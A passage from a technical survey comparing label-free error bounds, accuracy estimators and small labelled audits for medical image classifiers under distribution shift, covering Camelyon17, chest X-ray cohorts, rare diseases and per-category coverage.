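If the group contains 10% of the images and the audit model misplaces 3% of all images, the guarantee is only 57%. Smaller groups require a more accurate audit model but provide little data to train it.

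### Estimates for Camelyon17, and a missing bound

Rosenfeld and Garg list Camelyon17 with hospitals 1 to 3 as the source and hospitals 4 and 5 as separate targets, but they give no figure for either target, and their pooled results probably leave the dataset out. The disagreement bound should be easy to check on Camelyon17.

This is a pity, because the dataset is large enough to test the assumption about the critic with little slack from the sampling term. With 30,000 held-out source patches, 85,000 target patches and δ at 1%, the term comes to about 2 points, far less than the 10 or so it seems to have added on the 30 shifts.

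Two points would be too optimistic, though, because the term assumes independent examples, and patches from one slide are not independent. If all patches on a slide were right or wrong together, the hospital's ten or so slides would count as ten examples and the 30 source slides as 30, and the term would be 73 points. The right figure is somewhere between 2 and 73 points, and finding it requires labels to measure how strongly mistakes cluster by slide.

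Accuracy estimates do exist for Camelyon17. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) trained 30 networks for Camelyon17 and 30 for PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine categories whose training and test images come from different sites. They compared several of the confidence estimators described earlier and a method that counts how often two networks trained from different random starting points agree. They also added a distance check, which counts a patch as wrong if its features lie further from the training data than those of 99% of held-out source patches. The table shows the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

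| Estimator | Camelyon17 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of Confidences | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| ATC with distance check | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Agreement of two networks | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Agreement with distance check | 3.6 | 1.6 |

COT was the best of these estimators on Camelyon17 and by far the worst on PathMNIST, so a hospital that chose an estimator from its Camelyon17 results would have chosen badly for PathMNIST. COT assumes that the mix of classes doesn't change, which holds by design in the WILDS version of Camelyon17 because it contains roughly equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

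The distance check makes every accuracy estimate more pessimistic, because it can only add to the patches counted as wrong. Roschewitz and Glocker consider this the safer direction, since a low estimate prompts an audit. However, the estimate is still not a bound on the true accuracy.

An error of 3 to 7 points is about as large as the differences between training runs of one method. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* reports an accuracy of 77.9% ± 6.6 points at the test hospital for a method that aligns source and target features. A hospital therefore needs a bound for the exact network it installs, not for another network trained with the same method.

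### Chest X-rays from three cohorts

Accuracy is rarely what clinicians most want to know. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, also estimated sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged patients who are sick. They trained separate classifiers for fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on each of three public collections of chest X-rays, with 223,228, 160,861 and 112,120 images. They then tested each of the nine classifiers on about 22,000 held-out images from its own collection and on similar sets from the other two.

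The improved estimators handle positive and negative predictions separately. The split version of ATC, for example, uses one confidence cut-off for images the classifier flags and another for those it doesn't. It uses the two groups to estimate how many patients are true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, then calculates every other measure from those four counts.

On the home data, the accuracy estimates were within half a percentage point of the true value, except for average confidence, which was off by 2.4 points. The table shows the estimates' average error on the other two collections, in percentage points. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one.

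| Estimator | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 47.6 | 7.9 |
| ATC | 6.4 | 16.0 | 23.6 | 5.2 |
| ATC, split | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| Difference of Confidences | 6.8 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| Difference of Confidences, split | 3.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

The best estimate of accuracy was off by less than 3 points, but the best estimate of sensitivity was off by more than 10. These errors are also large compared with the losses a hospital would want to detect. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, reports that AUC often fell by nearly 5 to 10 points at outside hospitals. Those models perform a different task, but the AUC estimates for the X-rays were off by about as much.

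Flühmann and colleagues created their own shifts to see when the estimators fail. In one, they added two white bars to the images, mostly to those of patients with pleural effusion, so that the classifier learned to rely on them. They then tested it on sets with a growing share of images in which the bars indicated the wrong diagnosis. The estimates fell as the classifier's performance declined, but they were still too high where the decline was worst.

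In the other experiment, Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with the disease from 5% to 95%. The original share was 38%, and every estimator became inaccurate when it changed. For example, a classifier that flags 80% of sick and 10% of healthy patients has a precision of 83% when 38% of patients are sick, but 30% when 5% are. Precision falls because a larger share of the flagged patients are healthy, even though the classifier and the images of sick and healthy patients haven't changed. The estimates are wrong because the network's confidence reflects only part of this change. Flühmann and colleagues recommend running a separate check for such shifts alongside the estimator.

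Several other methods predict how a classifier will do elsewhere, but none gives a bound either. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates a change of scanner or patient group and measures the classifier's performance on the altered images. On chest X-rays, the simulated and real changes in performance correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. But the rank correlation was only 0.49, meaning the simulation ordered two randomly chosen cases correctly about three times in four. Changes of patient group were harder to predict than changes of scanner because their effects were smaller and more variable.

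*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models without labels and compares the ranking with their true performance in three shifts between hospitals. The best rank correlation was 0.943, which means one neighbouring pair of the six was in the wrong order. A hospital can use such a ranking to choose a model, but even the best of the six may perform too poorly to use.

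*Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* uses conformal prediction to estimate accuracy on mammograms, skin images and tissue slides from other institutions and scanners. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* predicts accuracy on outside data without using target inputs, based on how much a model has learned to rely on traces of how its data were collected. That prediction can't reflect anything specific to the hospital where the model is deployed.

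### Why a bound on error says little about rare diseases

If a disease affects 1% of patients, a classifier that never reports it is wrong on 1% of them but misses every case. A label-free bound of 3% on its error would be valid and tight, but useless to a doctor looking for that disease.

Every missed case is an error, so the missed cases make up at most as large a share of all patients as the bound allows. Dividing by the share of patients who are sick gives

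sensitivity ≥ 1 − (error bound) / (share of patients who are sick)

If the bound on the error rate is 3% and 20% of patients are sick, the classifier's sensitivity is at least 85%. If 5% are sick, it is at least 40%, and if 3% or fewer are sick, the bound guarantees nothing about sensitivity. The share of sick patients at the new hospital is unknown unless the hospital has records of it.

At a prevalence of 1%, guaranteeing 90% sensitivity would require an error bound of 0.1%. The sampling term in the disagreement bound falls to that level only with about 11.5 million examples each from source and target, and even then the classifier must make no mistakes on the source and the critic must not disagree with it at all. A bound on errors among sick patients only would solve this, but the hospital can't compute one without knowing which patients are sick. Flühmann and colleagues' split estimators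 don't need those labels, but they rely on the network's confidence, which a bound is supposed to avoid.

Tumour and normal patches are about equally common in the WILDS version of Camelyon17, but most tissue on a whole slide is usually normal. An error bound that looked tight on the benchmark could therefore be almost uninformative about missed tumours in routine work.

### Small groups of patients

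A small hospital may have only a few dozen recent patients. With 10,000 source patients, 50 target patients and δ = 1%, the sampling term in the disagreement bound is 22 percentage points. It is still 11 points with 200 target patients.

Alarms need less data because they only have to detect whether the classifier has got worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm called D3M, which draws many slightly different versions of the network's last layer instead of training a critic for each new hospital. It records the highest rate at which any of these versions disagrees with the main classifier on a batch of source data, and repeats this for many batches. It sounds the alarm if the rate on a new batch falls within the top 10% of the recorded rates. D3M no longer needs the source data after the initial training,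 which may matter where privacy rules forbid copying patient records to another site.

On Camelyon17, D3M raised an alarm at the new hospital in 89% of trials with ten patches and 99% with fifty. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, it raised an alarm in 38% of trials with ten patients, 25% with twenty and 69% with fifty, though the 69% figure varied by 33 points between runs. Detectron, an older method that trains new critics for every batch, detected the change in 82% of trials with fifty patients.

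D3M was also tested on internal medicine records, with models that predict which patients will die within 14 days. Performance barely changed when a model trained on records from before 2018 was applied to each later half-year, and D3M raised few false alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed clearly worse as older patients were added to the test data, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best of the other methods. So on these records D3M could distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one, though it doesn't measure how high the error has become.

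### Labels that depend on the hospital

Many patients have no label even in the source data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive-care records from several hospitals, where researchers know an outcome only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. Clinicians tend to test the patients they worry about. Suppose they test 40% of patients, and the classifier is wrong on 20% of those and on 5% of the rest. Its measured error is 20%, but its error over all patients is 11%. Every bound discussed so far starts from the measured source error, so it would start nine percentage points too high. If the classifier did worse on untested patients than on tested ones, the bound would start too low.

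The paper trains a simple model on one hospital's records and estimates its error at three others. Its method corrects for both the differences in patients between hospitals and the patients who were never tested, and it was the least biased of the methods compared at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected for only one of these problems could misrepresent the model's performance. The result is again an estimate, and it assumes covariate shift. A bound is also hard to check on such data, because the "true" target error comes only from patients whom doctors chose to test.

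Hospitals can also label the same picture differently. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels assigned from 650 chest X-rays with labels assigned from the radiologists' reports on them. After settling disagreements, the image annotators found pleural effusion in 136 X-rays, while the two report annotators found it in 92 and 93. Most reports left it unclear whether there was an effusion, so the report annotators could label only 195 and 219 of the X-rays.

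Suppose a classifier agrees perfectly with the 136 image labels. If a second hospital has the same images but takes its labels from reports and treats anything not mentioned as absent, the classifier will be wrong on at least 43 of the 650 images, or 6.6%. Because the inputs are identical, as in the earlier case of flipped labels, the importance-weighted and disagreement bounds would both equal the source error of zero, apart from their sampling terms.

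Large X-ray collections often use automatic tools to extract labels from radiology reports. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019) lists the extraction method as one possible reason networks do worse on collections they weren't trained on, and cites estimates that the labels are 10 to 30% less accurate than their makers reported. Some of the measured target error in X-ray studies may therefore come from wrong labels.

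## Comparing the bounds with each other and with a small labelled sample

No published study seems to test all four families of methods on the same classifier under the same shift. Breitholtz and Johansson come closest. They computed divergence and importance-weighted bounds on the same two tasks, but did not test a critic or prediction sets. The table therefore compares results from separate studies. For conformal methods, it gives the measured coverage, the target coverage and the average set size.

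| Study and method | Main assumption | Data and shift | Vacuous | Validity rate, or coverage | Mean gap, or set size | Target labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breitholtz and Johansson, additive | Both-wrong rate hardly changes | Digits, X-rays; constructed | On both tasks without data-dependent priors | Not given | Plotted only | Yes, in the formula |
| Same study, importance-weighted | Covariate shift, overlap, exact weights | Same | Same | Not given | Plotted only | Not in the formula |
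| Same study, multiplicative and MMD | Covariate shift, plus overlap or smooth errors | Same | Same | Not given | Plotted only, generally looser | Not in the formula |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, Dis² on features | Critic disagrees at least as much as the true labels | 30 image shifts, 7 purely natural | Not given | 100% | 0.28 | No |
| Same study, Dis² on logits | Same | Same | Not given | 98.9% | 0.15 | To prefer logits |
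| *ODD*, logits | Same outside the overlap, no extra mistakes inside it | Same shifts and one on text | Not given | 93.4% | 0.12 | To prefer logits |
| Marchant and colleagues, Dis² loss | Same as Dis² | 17 image shifts, 4 natural | 3 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 0.32 | To prefer logits |
| Same study, new loss | Same as Dis² | Same | 7 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 0.42 | To prefer logits |
| Correia and Louizos, sampled scores | No guarantee for the sets | Wildlife photos; natural | | 88.2%, goal 90% | 46 of 182 species | No |
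| Aolaritei and colleagues | Shift no larger than stated | Wildlife photos; natural | | 90%, goal 90% | About 7 of 182 species | To find the size of the shift |
| Wang and Goel, clipped weights | Covariate shift, learnable weights | Wildlife photos; natural | | About 80%, goal 80% | Not given | To see which caps worked |
| Siahkali and colleagues, source-tuned | Small shift within each category | Noisy digits and photos; constructed | | 52.5% to 90.9%, goal 80% | 2 to 5 of 10 labels, 25 of 100 | No |

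The results for Dis², ODD and the new loss cover networks without domain-adversarial training. Only these disagreement studies report a validity rate over many shifts, and most of their shifts are not natural. Target labels were also involved more often than the term "label-free" suggests. Even the importance-weighted bound benefited from labelled images of every kind found in the target.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

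The wildlife photos are the only natural shift in the table with results from two families. Dis² gave a vacuous bound there, while label-free prediction sets came close to their coverage target but contained 46 species on average. The two studies used different networks, so the results don't show which method would be more useful to an ecologist.

Other overlaps are smaller than they look. Rosenfeld and Garg used DomainNet, a collection of photos and drawings, as did Han and colleagues. But Rosenfeld and Garg trained on photos and tested on sketches, among other targets, while Han and colleagues calibrated on sketches and tested on photos. These shifts may well differ in difficulty.

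The bounds also apply to different classifiers. Dis² bounds the error of the deployed network, while Breitholtz and Johansson bound the average error over randomly drawn networks. They estimated that average from five pairs of draws, and their formulas have no term for the uncertainty in that estimate.

The mean gap also mixes valid and invalid bounds, which *ODD* reports separately. On ordinary networks where both bounds were valid, the mean gap was 0.16 for Dis² and 0.12 for ODD. Where Dis² was valid and ODD was not, Dis² was already tight, at about 0.05 above the true error, and ODD fell 0.025 below it.

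### A decision with a 20% error limit

Suppose a hospital accepts at most 20% error and uses a bound to decide whether to approve a classifier. If the gap between the bound and the true error is 15 percentage points, the hospital will approve the classifier only if its true error is 5% or less.

To see how many good classifiers this rejects, suppose we have 100 acceptable ones whose true errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. The last column gives the number of labelled target examples that would provide a margin of the same size. The next part explains the calculation.

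| Gap | Label-free bound with this mean gap | Highest true error approved | Acceptable classifiers rejected | Target labels for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None in the table above | 15% | 25 of 100 | 922 |
| 0.12 | ODD on logits | 8% | 60 of 100 | 160 |
| 0.15 | Dis² on logits | 5% | 75 of 100 | 103 |
| 0.28 | Dis² on features | None | 100 of 100 | 30 |

At a gap of 0.28, the hospital would reject even a perfect classifier. Dis² on features has the best validity rate of the label-free bounds, but with this limit it would usually be no more helpful than rejecting every classifier.

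These counts assume a constant gap, but real gaps vary. If the gap is 0.05 on half of the shifts and 0.25 on the other half, the mean is still 0.15, but the hospital rejects about 62 of the 100 classifiers instead of 75. Some classifiers pass when the gap is small, and a gap of 0.25 causes no more rejections than one of 0.20, because the hospital rejects every classifier in both cases. The counts also depend on the spread of true errors. If most candidates have errors between 10% and 20%, the hospital rejects nearly all of them at a constant gap of 0.15.

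Marchant and colleagues published individual bounds for four natural shifts. Only the classifier tested on a repeat collection of CIFAR10 photos met the 20% limit, with a true error of 9.3%. It would be narrowly approved under the Dis² loss, which gave a bound of 19.4%, but rejected under the new loss, which gave 28.7%. The improved critic found more disagreement, but using it would have changed the decision from right to wrong.

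The tighter bound, ODD, was invalid on 6 of 91 results, where it was too low by about 3 points on average. With a 20% limit on error, a miss of that size could lead a hospital to approve a classifier whose true error is 22%. Some hospitals might accept that risk in exchange for rejecting 60 good classifiers instead of 75, but they would have to decide that before seeing the bound.

### What a few target labels provide

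The alternative is to label some target examples. The hospital draws n examples at random from its own data, has an expert label them, and counts the classifier's mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

At δ = 0.01, about 100 labels give a margin of 0.15 and about 920 give 0.05. The guarantee doesn't assume covariate shift or overlap, doesn't need a critic, and holds even if every label has changed its meaning. It requires a random sample, correct labels and independent examples, so the hospital should take one patch from each of 100 patients.

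The number of mistakes in a random sample follows a binomial distribution, which the hospital can use to get a tighter bound. Suppose the classifier makes 5 mistakes on 100 examples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 20.2%, just over the limit. The exact binomial bound is 12.6%, the error rate at which 5 or fewer mistakes would occur only 1% of the time.

For a yes-or-no decision, the hospital can decide in advance to approve only classifiers that make at most one mistake on 31 labelled examples. A classifier with a true error of 20% has a 0.9% chance of passing, so the hospital approves an unacceptable classifier less than 1% of the time, whatever the shift. It approves about 31 of the 100 acceptable classifiers this way, compared with 25 using a label-free bound with a constant gap of 0.15. With 100 labels, it can allow up to 10 mistakes and approves about 54.

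Even a classifier with a true error of 5% passes the 31-example test only about 54% of the time, compared with 99% for the 100-example test. If the hospital sees two mistakes in its 31 examples, it also can't label another 31 and apply the same rule again, because each extra attempt adds to the chance of a wrong approval. If it wants several attempts, it has to divide the 1% between them.

Dis² also needs labels, but from the source. With unlimited unlabelled target data, its sampling term shrinks to √(4 · ln(1/δ) / (2n_S)), where n_S is the number of held-out labelled source examples. It therefore takes four source labels to get the same margin as one target label, before adding the critic's discrepancy. A developer with a large archive of source labels can easily supply these, but a hospital that bought the classifier without the data may be unable to compute the bound.

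### Labels for every category

Guaranteeing coverage in every category separately takes more target labels, and in July 2026 Han and colleagues worked out how many. They first tested how well labelled source data alone works on six shifts, with a coverage goal of 90%, using either a single threshold for all categories or a separate threshold for each. In the table, the figure before the arrow is for the single threshold and the figure after it is for separate thresholds.

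| Shift | Categories | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst category | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Human actions, new camera angle | 60 | 92.4% → 92.8% | 80.3% → 87.5% | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| Human actions, another dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 photos with added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
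| Office-Home, clip art to photos | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photos | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

On Office-Home, the single threshold covered 98.1% of all images but only 19.2% of the images in one category. Separate thresholds fixed most of that shortfall, but they made no difference when the sensor changed. On DomainNet they helped the worst category, but average coverage over the weakest tenth of categories fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size. The researchers note that a user cannot tell in advance from the source thresholds which of these outcomes to expect.

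Their remedy, which they call a target audit, sets a threshold for each category from labelled target examples of that category. The most cautious threshold that a sample can support is its highest score. That threshold gives less than 90% coverage only if all m examples happen to score below the category's 90% point, which has a probability of 0.9ᵐ. To be 95% sure of all K categories at once, with half of the 5% reserved for keeping the sets small, the method requires

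0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05 / (2K)

With 60 categories, this gives m = 74 examples of each, or 4,440 labels in total. If a category has fewer examples, the method puts it into every set, which keeps the guarantee but makes the sets uninformative about that category. The same formula gives 42 examples of each class, or 84 labels, for a classifier that sorts patches into tumour and normal, and 85 of each, or 15,470 labels, for the 182 classes in the wildlife photos.

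These are the minimum numbers of labels needed for a threshold to exist, and the resulting sets are still large. On the human actions with new people, 79 labels per category gave sets 4.4 times as large as ordinary calibration did on the same target labels, though ordinary calibration lacks the joint guarantee. The ratio fell to 2.9 with 99 labels per category and to 2.3 with 149, or 8,940 in total.

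Ordinary calibration on a small target sample can do worse than using no target labels. With 19 labelled target examples per category, average coverage over the weakest tenth of the actions was 75.7%. Thresholds set on about 334 source examples per category reached 79.3% with smaller prediction sets. Target calibration caught up only at about 42 examples per category. This shift was fairly mild, so having more source examples outweighed their coming from different people.

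The total number of labels needed provably grows in proportion to K · log K / ε², where K is the number of categories and ε is the amount by which each threshold may differ from the ideal one. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of labels, and going from 60 to 120 categories multiplies it by about 2.3.

No method based on such thresholds can avoid this growth if the user fixes the number of labels per category in advance. The proof groups the categories into pairs and gives each pair a hidden switch. Flipping the switch swaps the score distributions of the two categories but leaves the unlabelled inputs and the source data unchanged. Only target labels can reveal the switch's position, and a smaller ε makes the two positions harder to tell apart. The factor log K appears because the method has to get every switch right, so the chance of a mistake on each one has to fall as the number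 of switches grows. The proof does not rule out savings from choosing examples adaptively.

Rare categories require more labelling. If 1% of patients have a disease, finding 42 cases takes about 4,200 labelled patients on average. In a simulation with 345 categories, each needing 91 examples, the researchers drew about 31,400 labels, which would be enough if the categories were equally common. When the most common category was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the categories had too few examples for a threshold.

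### When labels are slow or late

Sometimes a user can't get even thirty-one labels in time. Zhou and colleagues call labelling slow and resource-intensive, and give fraud detection as a case where the data keep changing because fraudsters adapt to avoid being caught. A labelled sample from such data soon goes out of date. In other cases the labels don't exist yet. If a classifier predicts which patients will return to hospital within 90 days, nobody can label today's patients for three months.

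A label-free bound doesn't have this delay, so a user can recompute it every day. Recomputing Dis² requires training new linear critics. The experiments in *ODD* used 30 for each dataset, which takes a modest amount of computing.

Daily bounds need a larger sampling term to stay reliable over a year, however. If a hospital recomputes a bound with δ = 0.01 every day, the bound could fail three or four times a year just through unlucky samples. To keep the chance of any failure in the year at 1%, the hospital has to divide δ by 365, which makes the sampling term about 50% larger. With 10,000 source examples and 10,000 target examples a day, the term rises from 3.4 to 5.1 points. With 200 patients a day, it rises from 11 to 17 points, which alone takes up most of a 20% limit. A small hospital would do better to pool several weeks of patients, although it would lose some of the speed that made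 the bound attractive.

Repeated labelling has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the hospital tests the classifier once a month and wants to keep the chance of a wrong approval over the year to 1%, it needs 43 labels a month, or 516 a year, and can allow one mistake per test. Monthly labelling costs more than a label-free bound, but it also detects a change in the meaning of the labels.

A small labelled sample can also show that a label-free bound is wrong. Suppose Dis² bounds the error at 25%, and the classifier then makes 41 mistakes on 100 random target examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error is almost certainly above 25.8%, so the assumption about the critic has probably failed on this shift. If the classifier makes only 10 mistakes, the hospital has no evidence against the bound and can use it until the next labelled sample. The assumption must still hold for each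 new scanner, stain or patient group that arrives in the meantime.
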